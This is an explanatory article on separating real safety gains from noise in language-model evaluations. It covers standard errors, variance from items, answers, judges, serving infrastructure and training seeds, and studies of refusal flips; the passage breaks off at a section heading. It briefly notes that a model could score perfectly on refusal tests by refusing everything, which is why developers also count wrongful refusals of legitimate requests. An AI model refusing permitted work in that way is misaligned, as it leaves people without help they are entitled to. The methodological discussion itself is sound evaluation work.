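# Separating real safety improvements from run-to-run noise in model evaluations

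## The problem: when a safety score changes between model versions

Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, test each new version for safety before they release it. They give the model a set of questions or tasks, label its answers, and calculate the share that were acceptable. The larger developers publish these scores in a system card, a document that accompanies the release, often beside the scores of earlier versions so that readers can see whether the model has become safer. But scores also change by chance. The same model can answer the same question differently each time, and a different set of questions would have produced a somewhat different score. A change in score between two versions may therefore reflect a change in the model, chance, or both. Readers can use statistics to tell these apart if the developer reports enough information.

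### A published comparison

OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), which came out in April, compares four successive versions in nine categories of disallowed content. OpenAI built the test from difficult conversations of the kind its users actually have, and chose cases that its existing models did not yet handle well. The score is the share of responses that contain nothing OpenAI's policies forbid. In percent, with the change between the last two versions worked out, the results are:

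| Category | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.5 | Change, 5.4 to 5.5 (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violent illicit behaviour | 95.5 | 97.5 | 97.1 | 97.9 | +0.8 |
| Nonviolent illicit behaviour | 99.0 | 99.3 | 100.0 | 99.3 | −0.7 |
| Harassment | 70.6 | 81.0 | 79.0 | 82.2 | +3.2 |
| Extremism | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 92.5 | −7.5 |
| Hate | 80.8 | 92.7 | 94.3 | 86.8 | −7.5 |
| Self-harm | 92.6 | 96.1 | 98.7 | 95.9 | −2.8 |
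| Violence | 80.0 | 87.7 | 83.1 | 84.6 | +1.5 |
| Sexual content | 93.3 | 94.0 | 93.3 | 92.5 | −0.8 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 91.6 | 94.8 | 96.6 | 94.1 | −2.5 |

Three scores rose and six fell. OpenAI concludes that GPT-5.5 performs on par with its predecessor and that "for most categories, regressions are not statistically significant". That may well be right, but the card does not name the exceptions, and beside the table it does not give margins of error, the number of conversations in each category, or how often each version answered them. To check the claim, a reader would need both counts, and to know whether both versions faced the same conversations, how reliable the labelling is, and which statistical test OpenAI applied.

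The card for the previous version makes the sentence harder to interpret. In March, OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) reported statistically significant improvements over GPT-5.2 in two categories, nonviolent illicit activity and self-harm. In the April table, those gains were 0.7 and 2.6 points, and GPT-5.5 then lost 0.7 and 2.8 points in the same categories. If the gains were real, it is unclear why the losses would not be. One possible explanation is that the April scores differ from those behind the March claim, since OpenAI takes its comparison scores from the latest versions of older models and warns that they may differ slightly from the scores it published at launch.

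Later system cards give more detail in places. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), from September, includes margins of error for one set of tests, but for a drop in the score on hateful images it again reports only that the change is not statistically significant. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 describes election-integrity results as slightly lower than the previous version's "but within the margin of error". GPT-5.5 is no longer new (OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) followed in November), but its table is still hard to interpret.

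### What the tests measure

A test consists of items, each a single question, prompt or task. In one run, the model answers every item once. A judge, which may be a person but is often another model, labels each answer, for example as refusal or compliance. The score is the average of these labels. Safety tests differ mainly in what the judge looks for.

Refusal tests give a model harmful requests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model, covers 16 policy areas in seven languages and reports a harmless response rate, which is the share of prompts where the response did not help with the requested harm. A model could reach 100% by refusing everything, so Anthropic also tests sensitive but legitimate requests and counts how many the model wrongly refuses. Other organisations also measure both. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works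 on biological risk, has a benchmark of 542 biology prompts with one score for refusing hazardous requests and another for answering benign ones. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced an index meant to capture the balance between the two.

Even a simple refusal rate depends on how the developer sets up the model. When Anthropic tested the bare model, the harmless response rate fell from 96.94% for Fable 5 to 94.67% for Fable 5.1. With the standing instructions used on Anthropic's consumer site, the two versions scored 99.54% and 99.53%. An evaluator could therefore report a regression or no change, depending on which setup they looked at.

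Honesty tests come in at least two forms, which can give different results. One measures whether the model makes things up. On AA-Omniscience, a set of factual questions that the model must answer from memory, a judge marks each answer as correct, incorrect or an abstention. The net score is correct answers minus incorrect ones, with abstentions worth zero. Mythos 5.1 scored 0.57, slightly below Mythos 5, but the difference was within the error bars. It abstained less often and gave both more right answers and more wrong ones, so the net score barely reflects the change in behaviour. The other form measures whether the model will say what it does not believe. MASK, for example, first elicits the model's belief, then applies pressure through the user's message or the developer's instructions, and counts how often the model avoids contradicting itself. On the 904 prompts that Anthropic used,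 Mythos 5.1 did worse than other recent Claude models.

Tests of dangerous capability measure how much a model could help someone with bad intentions, so a higher score means more potential for harm. Developers usually compare the score with a fixed reference point as well as with the previous version's score. On a test of practical virology with images, Mythos 5.1 scored 0.58, while human experts averaged 0.221. OpenAI decided in advance that a 30-point increase on a set of biochemistry questions would call for further investigation, and GPT-5.5 gained 1.35 points.

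Comparisons with the previous version can be much less robust than comparisons with experts. Anthropic had updated the virology test to suit newer models. Mythos 5 beat Opus 5 by 0.59 to 0.55 on the updated test, but Opus 5 beat Mythos 5 by 0.59 to 0.56 on the older implementation. Anthropic does not consider these differences meaningful, which seems reasonable because all four scores are more than twice the expert average. But it means we can learn very little from how two models rank on this test.

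Refusals can lower a capability score, because a model that declines to answer a virology question gets no credit for knowing the answer. For one of its biology tests, OpenAI therefore reports a second score that counts every refusal as a success. Developers also vary the settings between tests. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI ran its safety tests at the lowest reasoning level it offers users, since most usage looks like that, and its capability tests at the highest, to find an upper bound. A refusal score and a capability score from the same system card may therefore come from running the model under quite different conditions.

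### From answers to a standard error

A language model writes by repeatedly drawing a fragment of text from a set of probabilities. The sampling temperature controls how much chance enters the draw. At zero the model always picks the most probable fragment, and at higher settings it picks less probable ones more often. This randomness is one reason answers vary between runs. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) notes that the same model, given the same prompts on different days, can respond differently.

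What we would like to know is the true score, the average a model would get over endless runs and endless items of the same kind. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, sets out the usual way to estimate it. Miller, a researcher at Anthropic, treats the items in a test as a random sample from an infinite pool of items that might have been in it. The measured score is then an estimate of the true score, and the standard error says how far off such an estimate typically is. When every answer either passes or fails, a measured score *p* on *n* items has a standard error of

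√( *p* (1 − *p*) / *n* ).

If a model refuses 90% of harmful requests on a test of 100 items, the standard error is √(0.9 × 0.1 / 100) = 0.03, or 3 points. The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score, from about 84% to 96%. If evaluators repeated the test many times with fresh items, about 95% of the resulting intervals would contain the true score. The standard error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of items, so halving it to 1.5 points takes four times as many items, or 400.

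Suppose a new version takes a test of the same size. Both scores have error, and for separate samples of items Miller combines their standard errors as √(3² + 3²), so the standard error of the difference is about 4.2 points. (When both versions answer the same items, a paired comparison is usually more precise.) By the common convention, a difference is statistically significant if chance would produce one at least that large less than 5% of the time when the true scores are equal. Here, the difference must be more than 1.96 × 4.2, or about 8.3 points. If the new version scores 84%, the six-point drop is not statistically significant.

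This procedure can go wrong in two ways. A false alarm is a significant difference between versions whose true scores are the same. With the conventional threshold, this happens in about 5% of such comparisons. A missed change is a change in the true score that the test does not detect. Power is the probability of detecting a change of a given size. If the true refusal rate drops from 90% to 85%, the model complies with harmful requests 50% more often, but a test with 100 items per version has a power of roughly 19%. With 1,000 items per version, the power rises to about 92%.

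A result that is "not statistically significant" is fair evidence that any change is small if the test was large, but close to no evidence if the test was small. This matters for OpenAI's table, which omits the item counts. The self-harm score, for example, fell from 98.7% to 95.9%. With 100 items per version, the standard error of the difference would be about 2.3 points, and the fall could easily be chance. With 1,000 items per version, the standard error would be about 0.7 points, and the fall would be nearly four times as large.

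The cards don't list item counts, but the March card allows a rough guess at the size of one category. If the score on nonviolent illicit behaviour really rose from 99.3% to 100%, and each version answered the same number of items, then the older model had a handful of failures and the newer one had none. If the two were equally good, each failure would be equally likely to come from either version, so the chance that all of them come from the same version is 1 in 16 for five failures and 1 in 32 for six. Only six or more would meet the conventional 5% threshold for significance. Six failures at a rate of 0.7% imply more than 800 answers, counting any repeated runs. If the April test was equally large, the drop back to 99.3% was as significant as the rise, which would make this category one of the unnamed exceptions. This inference relies on scores that OpenAI may have revised between the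 two cards, so it deserves only modest confidence.

### Three questions

A reader of a table like OpenAI's has to work out whether a particular difference is real, how many of the differences are real overall, and whether a real difference means the model is safer.

Answering the first question does not answer the second, because false alarms accumulate. Even if nothing had changed between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, nine independent comparisons at the 5% significance level would produce at least one significant result 37% of the time. A card with sixty such comparisons would contain three false alarms on average, and a reader who looks only at the most striking rows will tend to find them. Statistics can only partly answer the third question. A refusal score can rise because the model has started refusing harmless requests, or fall because of how the judge labels an answer. OpenAI attributes the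 low hate score in its table to translation requests that its policies allow.

Researchers who study mutual funds have long faced the second question. A mutual fund pools savers' money under a professional manager. There are thousands of these managers, and their yearly returns are so noisy that some build up excellent records by luck. If 1,000 managers had no skill and each had an even chance of beating the market in any year, about 31 of them would beat it five years in a row. Finance researchers have therefore developed methods to estimate how many outstanding records luck would produce, how many apparent successes are false, and whether the winners keep winning. Comparing model versions is much the same problem, but with a score on a limited set of items instead of a record over a limited number of years. It is also easier in one important way, because a developer who doubts a score can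 give the model the test again, while nobody can rerun last year's market.

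## Where the noise comes from: items, answers, judges, servers and training runs

Running a test again shows how much the model's answers vary, but not whether the test happened to contain easy items, whether the judge was lenient, or whether retraining the model from a different random start would have produced an equally safe one. These errors need different remedies, and more runs of the same test help only with the variation in answers.

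### Items and answers

Suppose a model refuses each item in a test with a certain probability. Item noise comes from differences between these probabilities, because another set of items would have had a different average. Answer noise comes from the model refusing an item in one run and complying in the next. Statisticians add the two up as variances, a variance being the average squared distance from the mean. By the law of total variance, for one answer to a randomly chosen item,

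total variance = item variance + answer variance.

If *pᵢ* is the probability that the model refuses item *i*, the item variance is the variance of *pᵢ* across items, and the answer variance is the average of *pᵢ*(1 − *pᵢ*). Dividing the total variance by the number of items and taking the square root gives the standard error of a score.

Take a model that always refuses 80% of the items and refuses the other 20% half the time, for a true score of 90%. The item variance is 0.8 × (1 − 0.9)² + 0.2 × (0.5 − 0.9)² = 0.04. The answer variance is 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.05. They add up to 0.09, which is the *p*(1 − *p*) of the usual formula, so a single run on 100 items has the familiar standard error of 3 points. Averaging several runs divides the answer variance by the number of runs but leaves the item variance as it was:

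| Runs averaged | Actual standard error (points) | Standard error estimated from the spread between runs (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0 | 2.2 |
| 4 | 2.3 | 1.1 |
| 10 | 2.1 | 0.7 |
| 100 | 2.0 | 0.2 |

An evaluator who ran this test ten times and estimated the error only from the differences between runs would report a third of the actual error. With 100 runs, they would report a ninth. The actual error can't fall below 2 points unless the evaluator adds items, because every run uses the same 100.

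Reruns may even show no variation. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, imagines two models that answer the same 100 true-or-false questions. One gets 50 right and the other 52. If each model always gives the same answers, the two-point gap will appear in every rerun. Yet each score would typically move by about five points on a new set of questions, so the gap is very weak evidence that the second model is better.

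Some well-known benchmarks base their error bars on reruns alone. Messing (2026) gives several examples in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, including Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests models on 89 command-line tasks. Its leaderboard calculates intervals from repeated trials of the same tasks, and these intervals don't overlap for four of the 16 pairs of neighbouring models. When Messing also allowed for variation between tasks and between harnesses (the software that connects a model to its tools), the intervals overlapped for all 16 pairs.

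Whether an interval of this kind is wrong depends on what the score is for. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), report AI 800-3 from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes benchmark accuracy from generalized accuracy. Benchmark accuracy is performance on the fixed set of questions in a benchmark, and generalized accuracy is performance on all potential questions of a similar kind. Benchmark accuracy has no item noise, so reruns are enough for an evaluator who only wants to measure that. It would be the right target for a driving theory test whose questions are all public. The true score of a safety test is a generalized accuracy, because users will mostly send harmful requests that are not in the test.

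Benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy can lead to different conclusions from the same data. In *New Report*, NIST's summary of the work, some pairs of models differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. A developer could correctly report that a new version does better on these 500 prompts without having good evidence that it does better on similar prompts. To get more precision from the same data, Keller and colleagues use generalized linear mixed models, which estimate each question's difficulty and each AI model's ability. Across 22 AI models and three benchmarks, this gave narrower intervals than simple averages did, but required more assumptions.

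All these calculations treat the items as independent draws, which they often are not. MGSM, for example, has 2,500 maths questions, which are 250 problems in several languages. A model that fails a problem in one language tends to fail it in others, so the test contains less information than its size suggests. Miller found a standard error of 0.86 points when he treated the questions as separate and 1.62 when he allowed for the grouping. For a reading test with many questions about each passage, allowing for the grouping tripled the standard error. A refusal test that translates or rewords a small set of harmful requests would have the same weakness.

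Answer noise is easier to reduce, but each extra run helps less. In Miller's example, where the probabilities of a correct answer are spread evenly between 0 and 1, a second run removes a third of the total variance, four runs remove half, and no number of runs removes more than two-thirds. Miller advises against lowering the temperature to reduce the noise further. At temperature zero, a model that got a true-or-false question right 60% of the time will always get it right, and one that got it right 40% of the time never will. This eliminates answer noise, but in the same example it triples the variance between items, from 1/12 to 1/4. The average score can also change, so the evaluator may precisely measure the model at a setting nobody uses.

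### How large they are in practice

Wang, a researcher at Meta, measured both kinds of noise with question-level results from many tests, comparing more than 100,000 pairs of models. The comparisons are paired, meaning they take the difference between two models on each question before averaging. For a typical pair with similar accuracy *p*, the variance of the difference per question is close to *p*(1 − *p*), half what it would be if the models answered separate sets of questions. In the earlier example of two versions that each score about 90% on 100 items, using the same items for both would reduce the standard error of the difference from 4.2 points to about 3.

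Wang explains this rule with a simple model of difficulty, in which most questions are either very easy or very hard for a given AI model. If the probabilities of a correct answer follow a U-shaped curve, the beta distribution with parameters *p* and 1 − *p*, then item variance and answer variance each make up half of *p*(1 − *p*). The same questions are hard for two similar AI models, so the item variance cancels when we subtract one score from the other. Their answer variances add up to *p*(1 − *p*), because each model's random choices are independent.

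In practice the item noise does not cancel completely, but Wang found that what remains is usually smaller than the answer noise. On MATH500, a set of 500 maths problems, the standard error from items was typically less than half of that from answers. For two training runs that started from the same model, it was about a sixth. This makes repeated runs much more valuable in a paired comparison than they are for a single score, since they reduce the larger part of the error. Wang illustrates the gain with HumanEval, a test of 164 programming problems, for models that solve about half of them:

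| Method | Standard error of the difference (points) | Difference needed for significance (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaired, one answer per question | 6 | 11 |
| Unpaired, averaged over many answers | 4 | 8 |
| Paired, one answer per question | 4 | 8 |
| Paired, averaged over many answers | 1–2 | 2–4 |

Pairing or averaging alone lowers the threshold from 11 points to 8. Together they lower it to between 2 and 4, because pairing removes most of the item noise and averaging removes most of the answer noise.

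The balance between item noise and answer noise depends on the settings. On CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code, answer noise was larger at a temperature of 0.8 and item noise was larger at 0.2, while the total stayed about the same. This is the shift that Miller warned about. Wang studied only tests with correct answers, which is a more serious limitation for our purposes. A model that refuses 97% of harmful requests may give the same response to nearly all of them every time, which would leave little answer noise to average away. Until someone measures how often refusals flip between runs on a given test, the *p*(1 − *p*) rule is a reasonable first guess at the total noise, but Wang's finding about which part is larger may not carry over.

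### Servers

A model often gives different answers to the same prompt even at temperature zero, where it should give the same one every time. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), by Horace He, traces the problem to the way computers add numbers. A computer stores a limited number of digits and rounds after each step, so the order of a sum can change its result. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0 because the 0.1 is lost in rounding, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1.

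He argues that the order of addition varies mainly because batch sizes vary, and not, as many engineers believed, because the cores of a graphics chip work in parallel and finish at unpredictable times. When he repeated one matrix multiplication 1,000 times on such a chip, the results were identical to the last bit. To save time, a server processes requests from several users together in a batch, whose size depends on how busy the server is. The software splits up its sums differently for different batch sizes, which changes the order of addition and therefore the rounding, so the last digits of a model's probabilities depend on how many other people are using the service.

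These tiny differences matter when two fragments are almost equally probable. He asked a Qwen model to write about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different texts. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 fragments. At the next one, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City", and the texts diverged further from there. In a refusal test, a near-tie would affect the result most at the point where the model starts to refuse or comply.

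Repeated runs reveal this noise, but runs in quick succession may understate it if server traffic stays similar. Messing cites work by Yuan and colleagues in which the computing infrastructure alone produced standard deviations of up to nine points in accuracy at temperature zero. Averaging over runs reduces this noise, as it does other answer noise. A developer can also remove it with software that adds numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. With such software, all 1,000 of He's texts were identical, but in a separate speed test it increased the time for a batch of requests from 26 seconds to 42.

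Removing this noise makes a score reproducible, but not necessarily more accurate. The model still resolves each near-tie arbitrarily, and the next version may resolve it differently. For this reason, Wang calls fixing the random seed a brittle remedy that works only for exactly the same model.

Infrastructure can also hide noise. When Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, tried to measure how consistently AI judges score the same answer, 99.8% of the repeats initially came back identical. The service relaying the requests had stored the first response and returned it again. Anand noticed because the responses carried the same identifiers. Evaluators whose reruns agree perfectly should check for stored responses before concluding that there is no noise.

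### Judges

An AI judge is a language model, so it may label the same answer differently on different occasions. An evaluator can detect this randomness by relabelling the answers with the same judge and instructions. Judges also differ in how strict they are, and their strictness depends on how the evaluator words their instructions. Relabelling won't reveal these differences, so the evaluator has to change the judge or the wording to see them.

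Messing measured the effect of this choice on AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the non-profit MLCommons. He collected four models' responses to 36 prompts, which gave 141 items after three exclusions. Three judges then labeled each response under differently worded instructions. The choice of judge accounted for 43.8% of the variance in the overall score. Another 16.7% came from judges disagreeing about particular items, and 12.4% from judges reacting differently to the wording. Differences between items within a hazard category accounted for only 20.8%. The pattern held when he dropped any one judge. In this application and one on political ideology, standard errors that ignored such sources were 53–70% too small, so the correct ones were roughly two to three times as large.

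More items do not help with this, as a simplified version of Messing's formula shows. With *N* items and *M* judges,

variance of the score = item variance / *N* + judge variance / *M* + item-by-judge variance / (*N* × *M*).

The middle term does not contain *N*. Suppose judges' average scores typically differ from their overall mean by 4 points, and 100 items contribute a standard error of 3 points. Ignoring the small last term, the total standard error with one judge is √(3² + 4²) = 5 points. With 10,000 items, the item part falls to 0.3 points, but the total is still about 4. An evaluator who counts only the items would then report an error of 0.3 points, which is more misleading than the original 3. Messing found this effect in data from Chatbot Arena, where people vote on which of two answers is better. Intervals based on one judge and one wording should have contained the panel's average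 95% of the time, but with 2,000 comparisons they did so only 78% of the time.

AILuminate is a rather extreme case, since 94% of the responses were safe and the variance came mainly from borderline ones. Changing only the wording of a judge's instructions can also shift a safety score substantially. Zhang (2026), in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, tested one judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, with 12 versions of its instructions, all with the same definition of harm. With each version, the judge labelled the same responses to 400 harmful requests from the HarmBench benchmark. The share of DeepSeek V3's responses labelled harmful ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%, while GPT-4.1's varied by only 2.1 points. Most of the variation came from requests involving copyright, with a swing of 39.6 points across the models, compared with at most 5.4 points in any other category.

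Messing, by contrast, found that wording on its own contributed less than 0.5% of the variance. One likely reason is that he averaged over three judges. A phrase that makes one judge stricter may not affect another, and his analysis counts that difference as an interaction between wording and judge. Zhang's main experiment had only one judge, so it could not separate this interaction from the effect of wording alone.

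### Why other studies find that judges hardly matter

Several studies suggest that judges are a minor source of noise. In *ReFigBench* (2026), one judge scored the same 10,000 outputs three times, and no average moved by more than 0.4 points. In the *Office Comprehension Benchmark* (2026), variation in the models' answers produced 1.6 to 3.1 times as much variance as the judging did. *EVA-Bench* (2026), a test of voice assistants, attributes 5.5–37.5% of the variance on its judged measures to the judge's randomness and 40.4–80.4% to differences between repeated conversations. But with two small judge models, *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) attributes 44.7% of the variance in scores to the judge's own randomness.

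Most of the disagreement arises because the studies varied different things. Those with reassuring results mainly measured how much judgments vary when the same judge repeats them, while Messing swapped one judge for another. The results can differ because a judge can be very consistent and still much stricter than other judges. *MÖVE* (2026), a German public-sector benchmark, measured both kinds of variation and found that the spread between three judges was two to four times as large as the spread between ten runs of one judge.

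A judge that is consistently too strict often does no harm when we compare versions. If it marks every version 4 points too low, the error cancels when we subtract one score from the other. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) shows that even a large shift can leave rankings intact. On an essay scale of 0 to 1,000, average scores ranged from 30 points above the human graders' to 189 below, depending on the judge, and statistics based on rank did not detect it. A claim that a model refuses more harmful requests than its predecessor therefore depends much less on the judge than a claim that it refuses 97% of them, provided the judge and its instructions stayed the same. Messing's larger standard errors allow for generalising to other judges, so they would usually be too large for this kind of comparison.

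The cancellation is not always complete. A stricter judge changes the verdict mainly on borderline answers, and one version may give more of those than another. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a lower harmful rate than GLM-5 under one of Zhang's wordings (5.8% against 7.9%) but a higher rate under another (16.8% against 15.0%). Models with very different rates kept their order, but successive versions of the same model often have similar rates.

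Judges may also favour particular models. In *CyclicJudge* (Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues, 2026), five models answered the 80 questions of MT-Bench, a test of general conversation, and then judged each other. Gemini 3 Flash beat Qwen 2.5 by 8.20 to 6.09 on a ten-point scale when GPT-5.2 was the judge, but the two tied at 8.02 when Qwen was. A constant difference in strictness between the judges would have shifted both models' scores equally, so it can't explain why the gap disappeared. A developer whose judge is closely related to one of the versions under test has reason to worry about this kind of bias.

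Anand analysed this interaction between model and judge in 350,000 judgments. Like the judge variance in Messing's formula, it does not shrink as items are added, but unlike simple strictness, it does not cancel out when two models are compared. With one judge scoring MT-Bench answers from 0 to 5, a difference had to exceed 0.63 points with 30 items, or 0.54 with 80, to be distinguishable from noise. All 17 MT-Bench improvements that Anand found in published papers were smaller than that. These figures come from a panel of nine judges that included a deliberately weak one and an outdated one, and the interaction was considerably smaller among the six current judge models. The figures also concern answer quality, which is more a matter of taste than whether a model helped someone build a bomb.

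Evaluators can reduce judge error by using several judges, without making more judge calls. Zhu and colleagues rotate the judges across the answers, so that each labels an equal share and their average differences in strictness cancel. With five judge calls per question, a single judge disagreed with the full panel about the top model 51% of the time, and rotation reduced this to 20%. Evaluators can also show the judge both answers and ask which is better. Anand found that this almost eliminated the interaction, but the answer shown first won 8.6 percentage points more often, so evaluators should present each pair in both orders.

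### Training runs

Training a model also involves chance. The training seed determines, for example, the order of the training data and the starting values of some parameters. Two models that differ only in their seeds can have different true scores, and rerunning the evaluation on only one of them will not reveal the difference, however often it is repeated.

*Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) fine-tuned small Llama models on harmless data, five times per set-up with different seeds. The models always became more harmful than the original, but by varying amounts. In the most extreme case, the harmfulness score was 0.73 with one seed and 0.82 with another. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) compares two seeds for each of three versions of a safety training method. The largest gap between seeds was 4.1 points in the refusal rate for political requests and 8.0 points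 in the refusal rate for harmless requests on an over-refusal test. Variation between training runs can also be tiny. In *StudentSim* (2026), which trains models to imitate individual chess players, one of the main scores was 0.515 with a standard deviation of 0.0009 across three runs.

Most of this evidence concerns the later stages of training in small models. We know much less about large models trained from scratch, since few developers would pay to train one twice. According to *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026), no earlier research on how models refuse had compared separate pretraining runs on the same data mix.

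A larger test will not remove this variation. As Wang points out, a seed affects a model's answers to many items at once, so its effects do not average out across items as answer noise does. The remedy is to train more models, which can be very expensive. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a set of practical lessons from reinforcement learning, estimates how many models are needed when scores have a standard deviation of about 5 points between seeds. Showing that one training method beats another by 5 points would take 16 trained models per method, and showing a 2-point gain would take about 99.

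Developers do not need to repeat training with different seeds to compare two released models. If GPT-5.5 refuses more harmful requests than GPT-5.4 because of a lucky seed, its users still benefit. The seed matters when the claim is about a method, for example that a new kind of safety training makes models refuse more. A higher refusal rate could then come from the method or the seed, and the developer would need to train several models with the new method and several without it to tell which. *StudentSim* reports variation between training runs for its own method but not for GPT-5.4, which it used as a finished product.

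Wang compared pairs of models that differed only in their training seeds. On one test of factual questions, he found statistically significant differences more often than chance in the items and answers would explain. Those differences were probably real, even though the training method was the same. A system card that reports a significant improvement may therefore be right about the new model without giving good evidence that the change in training caused the improvement, or that the next model trained the same way will be equally safe.

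## What repeated runs of refusal and honesty tests have found

Researchers have now repeated several safety tests often enough to show how much the results vary, mostly with small open models that are cheap to run. Larsen (2026), in *The Instability of Safety*, gave 876 harmful prompts to four models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. Each model answered every prompt 20 times, five times at each of four temperatures between 0 and 1. Claude 3.5 Haiku then labelled all 70,080 responses as refusal, partial compliance or compliance. Depending on the model, 18–28% of the prompts received more than one label:

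| Model | Refusal rate (%) | Prompts that changed label, all 20 runs (%) | Five runs at temperature 0 (%) | Five runs at temperature 1 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 78.5 | 18.4 | 4.9 | 12.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 79.3 | 27.3 | 5.1 | 23.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 81.3 | 26.3 | 9.2 | 22.8 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 92.5 | 27.7 | 12.0 | 18.4 |

Most evaluators would see fewer flips than this between two runs of one test. Larsen's main figure combines runs at different temperatures, while a developer would normally test at one. The figure also rises with the number of runs. If a model refuses a prompt 95% of the time, two runs will disagree about 10% of the time, but 20 runs will include at least one disagreement 64% of the time. Flip rates from studies with different numbers of runs are therefore not comparable. The flip rate also depends on how responses are labeled. On average, 24.9% of prompts flipped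 with three labels, compared with 17.8% when Larsen counted partial compliance as compliance and 11.4% when he counted it as refusal.

Some of the flips came from the judge. At temperature 0, Qwen 2.5 gave identical text all five times for 154 prompts, but the judge still gave mixed labels for nine of them. For Llama, this happened with only one prompt in 643. Larsen had left the judge at its default temperature of 1, which probably contributed.

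The flips were also concentrated in requests where it is unclear what a model should do. Larsen sorted the prompts by keyword and called a prompt unstable if fewer than 16 of its 20 responses shared a label. By this measure, 89% of the 112 copyright requests were unstable, and none of the 15 self-harm requests were. Copyright requests also caused most of the variation in results between judge instructions in Zhang's study. Part of the instability may therefore come from an unclear rule about copyright and have little to do with how reliably these models refuse dangerous requests.

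### Flips at temperature zero

Larsen's models flipped even at temperature 0, where batching on the server can change the answers. *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving* (Kadadekar, 2026) measured this effect on refusals. Three models with 1 to 3 billion parameters answered the same prompts in batches of different sizes, producing 31,410 scored answers. Safety labels changed in 0.51% of cases and capability labels in 0.14%.

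Later checks did not confirm this difference, which had seemed to suggest that refusals are unusually fragile. A reviewer read 63 of the candidate flips and found that only 17 were real changes in behaviour. In most of the others, the model had reworded its answer and the automatic scorer had mislabelled it. The corrected rate was about 0.16%, although this relies on one person's judgement. When Kadadekar extended the study to 15 models and 127,224 records, safety labels changed about as often as capability labels. Flip rates for individual models ranged from zero to 2.39%, and the models whose wording changed most often also flipped most often.

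Kadadekar also confirmed that batch size was the cause. Of 55 answers that had seemed to flip, 22 flipped again with standard software, and none flipped with software that removes the effect of batch size.

Larsen's flip rates at temperature 0 are much higher, partly because he counted changes over five runs. Even over two runs, his Llama model's results would have differed on roughly 2–3% of prompts. The studies also differ in their prompts, labels and the randomness of their judges, and it is hard to say how much each contributes to the gap.

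A judge's verdicts can also vary at temperature 0. In *Necessary but Not Sufficient*, Tamba (2026) examined the judge in safety-testing software from Japan's AI Safety Institute. The software did not set a temperature, so the provider applied its default of 1, and verdicts on the same borderline item disagreed up to about half the time over 20 runs. At temperature 0, where the judge picks the most probable token at every step, one or two of seven borderline items were still unstable. Tamba made 690 calls but tested only those seven items, all near the pass mark, so the results cannot be used to estimate how often verdicts flip in a complete test. Earlier studies of judges in general, cited in *Reliability without Validity* (2026), found less variation, with judges repeating their verdict more than 95% of the time at temperature 0 and as little as 70% of the time at temperature 1.

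### From flips to the total score

Many items can flip while the total score barely moves. Suppose that between two runs of a test with *n* items, *b* items change from refusal to compliance and *c* items change from compliance to refusal. The refusal rate then changes by

(*c* − *b*) / *n*.

If nothing about the model or the test has changed, flips in the two directions are equally likely. A model that refuses an item with probability *p* has a *p*(1 − *p*) chance of refusing and then complying, and the same chance of complying and then refusing. The flips therefore tend to cancel. If they are independent, the score typically changes by about √(*b* + *c*) / *n*, where *b* and *c* are the numbers of flips in each direction and *n* is the number of items. With 1,000 items and 100 flips, this is √100 / 1,000, or 1 percentage point. If all 100 flips went in the same direction, the score would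 change by 10 percentage points.

In Larsen's data, nearly a quarter of the prompts changed label for Llama at temperature 1, but on average only 7.4% of the responses to a prompt differed from its most common label. A prompt's answer variance cannot exceed this share, so answer noise adds a standard error of at most √(0.074 / 876), or 0.9 percentage points, to the refusal rate from one run. For the other three models, the limit is between 0.6 and 0.9 points.

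This also helps show whether answer noise matters as much for refusals as for maths problems, which Wang's measurements left open. The usual formula, which covers noise from both items and answers, gives Llama's refusal rate a standard error of 1.4 points. Answer noise therefore makes up at most 45% of the variance, close to the half that Wang's simple model of difficulty predicts. The upper limit is 21% for Gemma and 79% for Qwen 3, so the balance can differ a lot between models. If two versions resembled Llama and item noise cancelled completely in a paired comparison, a single run of each on all 876 prompts could establish a difference of about 2.6 points.

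Tests of other abilities show the same pattern. In *AgentLens* (2026), a coding test, GLM-5.1 had inconsistent results on 16 of 32 scenarios, passing each in some runs and failing it in others. Over five runs, the overall index had a standard deviation of only 0.94 on a 100-point scale, partly because passing is just one component of it. In the tests that *Benchmark Factory* (2026) describes, up to a sixth of verdicts changed when the same judge graded again, but these changes accounted for hardly any of the variation in scores. Most of the variation came from differences between tasks, followed by differences between judges.

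### When flips do not cancel

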